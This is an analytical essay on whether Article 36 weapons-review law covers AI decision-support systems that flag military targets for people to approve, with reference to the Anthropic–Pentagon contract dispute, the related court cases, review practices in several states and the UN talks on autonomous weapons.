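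Neither prohibition seems to cover software that suggests a target for a person to approve. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran. The reported use therefore appears consistent with Anthropic's terms, although President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude only hours before the strikes. Two days before the war, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to particular military operations.

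Anthropic's stated reason for one of its limits is harder to confine to autonomous weapons. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. An unreliable target suggestion can be just as deadly if the person approving it has no time to check it. Anthropic could reply that a human check catches many errors, and that intelligence analysis has many uses besides strikes. The strength of that reply depends on how people carry out the check, and the court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

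A supplier could write stricter terms, such as requiring independent evidence for every target its model suggests. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that could endanger military systems.

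The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations" and that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the public. This argument has force because voters can't remove a software executive. But officials who insist on deciding alone how to use a model have a weak case for blaming the supplier when they use it badly, unless the supplier hid a defect.

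Courts have disagreed about the designation. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. Both cases concern whom the Pentagon must do business with, so neither ruling settles who answers for a wrong target.

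On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

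## Does weapons review law cover systems that do not fire?

The courts hearing Anthropic's case won't decide whether a language model may lawfully help choose targets. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides a procedure for asking that kind of question before a system is deployed. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only flags things for people to look at.

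### What Article 36 requires and whom it binds

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because of the words "some or all", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, as well as approve or reject it outright. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon approved for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against people. The reviewer must consider every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law, but only for the system's normal or expected use. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons review explains that states need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

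Each state reviews its own weapons. Some governments proposed an international review mechanism during the treaty negotiations, but it did not win wide support, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025). The government experts who prepared the negotiations had already discussed a battlefield so automated that "the soldier plays an increasingly less important role".

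More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but the United States and Israel, whose flagging systems are the best known, are not. Compliance seems poor even among the parties. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, which would be at most about one party in nine. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the real number may be higher.

The United States and Israel would still have a duty to review weapons if it were part of customary law, which can bind states that have not joined a treaty. A rule becomes customary when states follow it widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. Those who consider the duty customary point to the large number of parties to the treaty and to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which already contained a duty of review. But a custom is hard to prove when nearly every state has joined the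 treaty, because a state may be reviewing weapons only because the treaty requires it. The practice of states outside the treaty therefore carries special weight, and it does not support a customary duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has called legal review the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not called it an obligation.

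Another argument starts from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. The ICRC derives a duty of review from this article, and Buchan partly agrees. A state can hardly ensure that its forces obey the law if it gives them equipment without checking whether they can use it lawfully. This is probably the best argument that the United States had to review Maven in some form. But the duty covers only humanitarian law and arises only just before a system enters service, whereas Article 36 covers all international law and applies from the first study. The Article 1 duty is weaker because a reviewer who first sees a badly designed system at that late stage can do little except restrict its use or reject it.

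### Weapon, means or method

The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". On the narrow reading, Article 36 covers only things that cause harm directly. Lawyers generally understand a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence. A 1979 US Army regulation limited weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Lawyers also used to treat "means" as another word for weapons.

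The rule's purpose also gives the narrow reading some support. Most of the specific bans that the ICRC guide tells reviewers to check concern things like poison, gas, mines and blinding lasers, which hurt people in forbidden ways. A list of trucks cannot hurt anyone by itself. Workload is another argument for the narrow reading. If software needs review because a commander relied on it, maps, radios and weather forecasts may need it too, and a ministry with three reviewers might not have time to review its missiles.

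Defenders of the broad reading can reply that the treaty lists "weapon", "means" and "method" separately, and that the last two would add nothing if they referred only to weapons. Many lawyers now define a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. The broad reading also fits the aim of preventing unlawful attacks, since a lawful missile can be used in an unlawful attack if someone aims it at the wrong building.

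The narrow reading would also make the duty easy to avoid. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a targeting sensor bought as a critical component of a missile system should be included in the review of that missile. If an army bought the same sensor separately and had an officer read its output to the missile crew, the sensor would affect the attack in the same way, but on the narrow reading nobody would have to review it.

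The broad reading seems closer to the text, but it is hard to limit. A tanker aircraft also has a direct impact on what a bomber force can do, yet a lawyer who examined the tanker would learn very little about the choice of targets.

The word "method" could extend a review beyond equipment. The ICRC guide includes the ways forces will use a weapon under their doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. A reviewer could then examine a plan to attack junior fighters in their homes from a machine-made list, with 20 seconds to check each name. Buchan reads the word more narrowly, as the general way of using a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing, and leaves out specific tactics and procedures. A policy of bombing people at home might still count as a method, but the 20-second check probably would not. Leaving out such procedures would be a serious omission if, as the evidence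 from Gaza suggests, they can do more harm than the software's errors.

### Where the proposed tests draw the line

Buchan applies the "direct impact" test to Israel's systems and concludes that Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" are means of warfare because they help staff identify or locate the enemy, even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify. This boundary is not always clear, because a map that shows a school beside a barracks becomes part of targeting as soon as an analyst consults it.

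Klonowska has proposed a test based on how states use the treaty's terms. An item needs review if it meets all four conditions: it makes humanitarian law harder to apply, is integral to military decision-making, has a significant impact on operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. The tanker aircraft would not need review under this test, since it does not make the law harder to apply. However, the conditions are vague, so states that want to avoid a review can argue about what is "significant" or "critical".

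In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano draw on the legal review of cyber weapons. Cyber tools capable of inflicting harm and destruction need review, while those meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict do not. Software that a company wrote for civilian customers needs review once a military acquires it for use in conflict. The comparison helps with when to review a system and how to handle software that changes, but it is less helpful in deciding which systems need review. A cyber weapon can wreck a power station's controls by itself, whereas a detector does damage only when someone acts on its output, so a test that requires a tool to be able to cause harm by itself would exclude most flagging systems.

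The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, says that a state must review any decision-support system that forms part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which the state expects to use one. For all other systems involved in military decisions to use force, detain or intern, it recommends a review at least as good practice.

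Blanchard and Bruun think that autonomous weapons clearly need review, but that it is less clear how far the duty extends to decision-support systems, which inform legal assessments rather than execute them. They do not offer a test for deciding this, and they add that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

Goussac and Liivoja think that arguing too much about definitions can make reviews less useful. They recommend a functional approach, which they credit to the legal scholar Damian Copeland. Under this approach, the reviewer asks what a system does, whether international law regulates any of its functions, and whether the force can use the system in compliance with that law.

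### Three systems under the tests

The table applies these tests to three invented systems. The first detects vehicles and sends the detections to a strike headquarters, the second ranks intelligence reports by importance, and the third ranks the wounded for treatment.

| What the test looks for | Vehicle detector | Report ranker | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to cause harm by itself | Only if linked to a weapon | No | No |
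| Direct impact on offensive capability | Yes | Yes, if analysts use it to find targets | No |
| Klonowska's four conditions | Yes | Probably, if analysts use it to find targets | No |
| Part of the process of using a weapon | Yes | Yes, if analysts use it to find targets | No |
| Any function that the law regulates | Yes | Yes, if it informs attacks or detention | Yes |

Weapons review law clearly covers the detector on every reading except the narrow one. Even on the narrow reading, the law would cover it if engineers connected it to a launcher so that the two formed a single system.

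Whether the report ranker needs a weapons review depends on how it is used. Suppose it ranks 200 reports a day, and analysts have time to read the top 40. Report 41 contains the news that the rocket unit has left a farmer's shed. If the analysts are preparing a weekly summary for ministers, the summary will be slightly out of date. If they are filling target folders, the ranking has helped to keep the shed on the target list. The program therefore needs a review in the second case but not in the first. If targeting staff begin to borrow it from the analysts who write the summary, it may come to need a review without anyone buying or changing anything.

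The triage tool meets only the functional test. Yet a version that favoured the medic's own unit would breach the First Geneva Convention whenever that preference changed the order of treatment, and under the other four tests nobody would have had a reason to review it. The functional approach is therefore the best of the five, at least as policy. It is harder to defend as an interpretation of Article 36, because a tool for treating the wounded is not a means of warfare in any ordinary sense.

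A face-matching system at a checkpoint falls between these cases. The body of the ICRC's submission says that states should review AI used in detention operations, but its list of recommendations calls this good practice unless the system is also connected with the use of weapons. A person could therefore spend months in custody because of software that no lawyer had to review.

### What states say they review

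According to Buchan, the United States reviews only "weapons or weapon systems", not means and methods of warfare more generally. An American detector would then need review only as part of a weapon system. Buchan regards the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to firing at it. A person who has to approve each target interrupts that chain. On this reasoning, much of Maven would fall outside the American policy, although it comes closer to being covered when an operator approves a target and the software completes the connection to the weapon.

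Britain, Australia and the Netherlands are party to the protocol. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) says reviews assure commanders, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. Britain reviews equipment even if another country already uses it and has reviewed it. Australia's 2024 guide lets reviewers approve something as generally lawful but subject to conditions. The Dutch position, set out jointly with Switzerland in 2017, covers weapon systems and any sensor critical to one. Belgium also reviews existing weapons whose function changes, for example because of a new accessory, as an officer explained on an ICRC blog.

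None of these positions makes clear whether a state would review a stand-alone flagging system, and neither does Israel's. Lawyers also disagree about whether Israel regularly reviews weapons at all. Review results are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell which systems passed, failed or were never reviewed.

States can be open about their review procedures without revealing the results. Fourteen of them compared their practice at a British-run forum in 2015, and France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures. It would be useful if each state also disclosed whether its procedure covers decision-support software.

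A state that buys a flagging system from abroad cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another government's review. Buchan explains that the buyer must conduct its own review, partly because it may use the product in ways the seller never considered. NATO has bought its own version of Maven, and it is unclear whether each member must review software that it uses only through the alliance. Most members are party to the protocol, but NATO itself is not.

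### What a reviewer could examine

If a state decided to review the vehicle detector, the legal reviewer would probably start with its error rates, but the law of war sets no maximum. Article 36 requires a legal rather than a technical assessment, so an error rate matters only as evidence of whether the force can use the system lawfully. A rate that is acceptable when analysts check every flag against another source may be unacceptable when the flags go straight to a pilot.

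A review should test the system together with the people who will use it. In a hypothetical trial, analysts receive 200 flags that the organisers know to be wrong. They approve 10 of them when they have five minutes per flag, and 60 when they have 30 seconds. The software is the same in both cases, so a review of the software alone would miss the difference. The reviewer could approve the detector on condition that analysts get at least five minutes per flag, except when an attack on the analysts' own side is imminent.

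If tests show that most people trust the system too much under pressure, such trust is part of its expected use, so reviewers should not dismiss a hurried approval as misuse. The ICRC accordingly wants reviews to consider users' tendencies, including automation bias.

The interface and the data matter for the same reason. The ICRC recommends that users be able to challenge an output and see how recent the underlying data is and how much weight each dataset has. It also recommends testing with realistic civilian activity and enemy deception, and telling users if the developers have tested a system only in simulation. A reviewer could ask an analyst to find the oldest piece of evidence behind a flag. If this takes ten minutes and the headquarters allows only two, analysts cannot use the date in practice.

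Buchan describes how a reviewer might set conditions on the use of a robotic vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, the vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist of the conditions for using it. A similar checklist for the detector might allow its use on desert roads in daylight, but not on farmland until someone has tested it there.

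Some problems are harder to find. Buchan warns that a good test record may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain how the system tells its targets apart. An enemy could also alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. The legal reviewer doesn't have to be an engineer, but needs to understand enough to ask about these problems and needs enough time with people who can answer. Those people often work for the supplier. Goussac and Liivoja point out that companies may have extensive performance data, but contracts and trade secrets can make the data difficult to share.

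### Systems that change after approval

Unlike a rifle, a detector may be updated a dozen times within months of passing review. Under Article 36, a state must review an existing system again if a change makes it "new". The ICRC guide counts a weapon as new if it has been modified since passing a review. Buchan would require a new review only for a material change, such as turning software that defends a military's own networks into software that attacks the enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Britain's policy goes further and requires another review after any change in use or capability. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to cover their whole life, including their time in service.

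Buchan's rule avoids endless reviews, but small changes can add up without triggering one. Suppose engineers update the detector every two weeks, and each update raises the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody would call one such update material. After a year and 26 updates, the share has risen from 5 percent to 10.2 percent. In the earlier survey of 9,900 civilian vehicles, that would mean 1,010 false alarms instead of 495. The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the last version that lawyers approved, rather than with the previous update. The approval could also state a limit, say 6 percent, above which the military must stop using the system until someone has reviewed it again.

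A change can matter without affecting the detector's accuracy. If a new screen no longer shows confidence scores, the software finds the same trucks as before, but analysts may approve more of its mistakes. Vestner and Borgesano mention a standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that standard, minor changes that do not alter operational effects need no new review. Whether the new screen counts as minor depends on how people behave when they use it, so the developer would have to test it with users.

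A detector can quickly become less reliable without any change to the system itself, for example if an enemy repaints its launchers or starts moving them on farm trucks. Article 36 does not clearly cover this case, because the system is not new and the force is using it as before. The ICRC recommends re-testing when experience in a conflict shows that results fall short of expectations. This works only if the force looks for the system's errors afterwards, which many forces do badly.

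Full reviews would be too slow for some of these changes. Germany reviews cyber tools as part of planning each operation, and Vestner and Borgesano suggest this as a model for AI. The lawyers would then see the current version of the system and know where it will be used. But they would be working for a commander who wants to start the operation, so this approach suits updating an independent review better than replacing one.

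### Whether a review would have caught a stale record

Reviewers following the ICRC's recommendations would have asked how old Maven's data was and whether users could see its age. They could easily have found the weakness that contributed to the bombing of the school in Minab, because government auditors had already reported it. They could have required a recent image of every fixed target as a condition of approval. They probably would not have found the school itself, because a weapons review examines a system, not each record it uses.

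Article 36 also applies only when something is new. The target database was old, and there was no software update when its entry for the school became wrong. If the treaty had bound the United States and the broad reading had applied, the natural time for a review would have been when Maven was adopted.

If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as CNN's sources say, they could also have bypassed even a good condition set by a lawyer. Reviewers should therefore prefer conditions that engineers can build into the software, such as a block on targets with expired records.

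### Duties that apply to every attack

The duty to take precautions in attack is a more direct safeguard against outdated records than weapons review. It binds the United States and applies to every attack, whatever software the force uses. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, whether or not a database counts as a means of warfare.

But a commander can't redesign a screen or retrain a model between strikes. If a platform doesn't show how old its records are, each commander who uses it has to discover the problem separately, and some will discover it only after killing someone. A review lets the state fix the problem once for all of them. The two duties work best together, and the ICRC guide recommends that reviewers write their conditions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures, where commanders will see them when planning an attack.

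Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that an adviser's opinion could replace a formal review for cyber tools. Buchan doubts that advisers in the field will have the technical knowledge or the contact with engineers needed for complex AI. Advisers are better placed to notice that a headquarters is using the detector on farmland when it is approved only for deserts, but they can do this only if someone gives them the approval and its conditions.

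A state can also review any system as a matter of policy. The American review system already works this way, and the Pentagon could extend it to Maven, detention software and triage tools without any change in international law. A policy can go further than Article 36, but a new defence secretary can cancel it. The Pentagon's civilian protection programme was based on policy, and most of its jobs disappeared within a year.

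### Political commitments and the UN talks

Two international documents mention legal reviews of military AI, but neither creates a binding duty. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and the Blueprint for Action came from the 2024 summit of governments on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both deal with military AI in general, so they avoid the dispute about what counts as a weapon. They also let each government decide which systems to review and how thoroughly. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) gives separate guidance from a global commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the first REAIM summit in 2023.

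The main UN talks concern autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons and whose members decide by consensus. The treaty's expert group met for the last time from August 31 to September 4, 2026. In a working paper for that session, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

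The convention's review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be legally binding. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called this an "empty agreement".

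A treaty on autonomous weapons would have done little about flagging systems, which the ICRC does not count as autonomous weapons when a person makes the decision. However, the ICRC also wants states to rule out feeding a decision-support system's target recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. That would stop an army from connecting a list like Lavender's to a drone that needs no further approval, but it would not affect an officer who approves the same names one at a time.

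In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found no international forum dedicated to decision-support systems and described three options. States could add these systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise but might crowd the agenda or cover only the software closest to a weapon. They could start a separate process, which would take time and money and might produce contradictory rules. Or they could address military AI only in general terms, which is flexible but unlikely to produce detailed safeguards.

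The first option is less attractive after the result in Geneva, where a single government can block progress. A separate process looks more promising, perhaps in the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote and adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024. Its resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly could ask governments to report whether their weapons reviews cover software that selects targets for people to approve.
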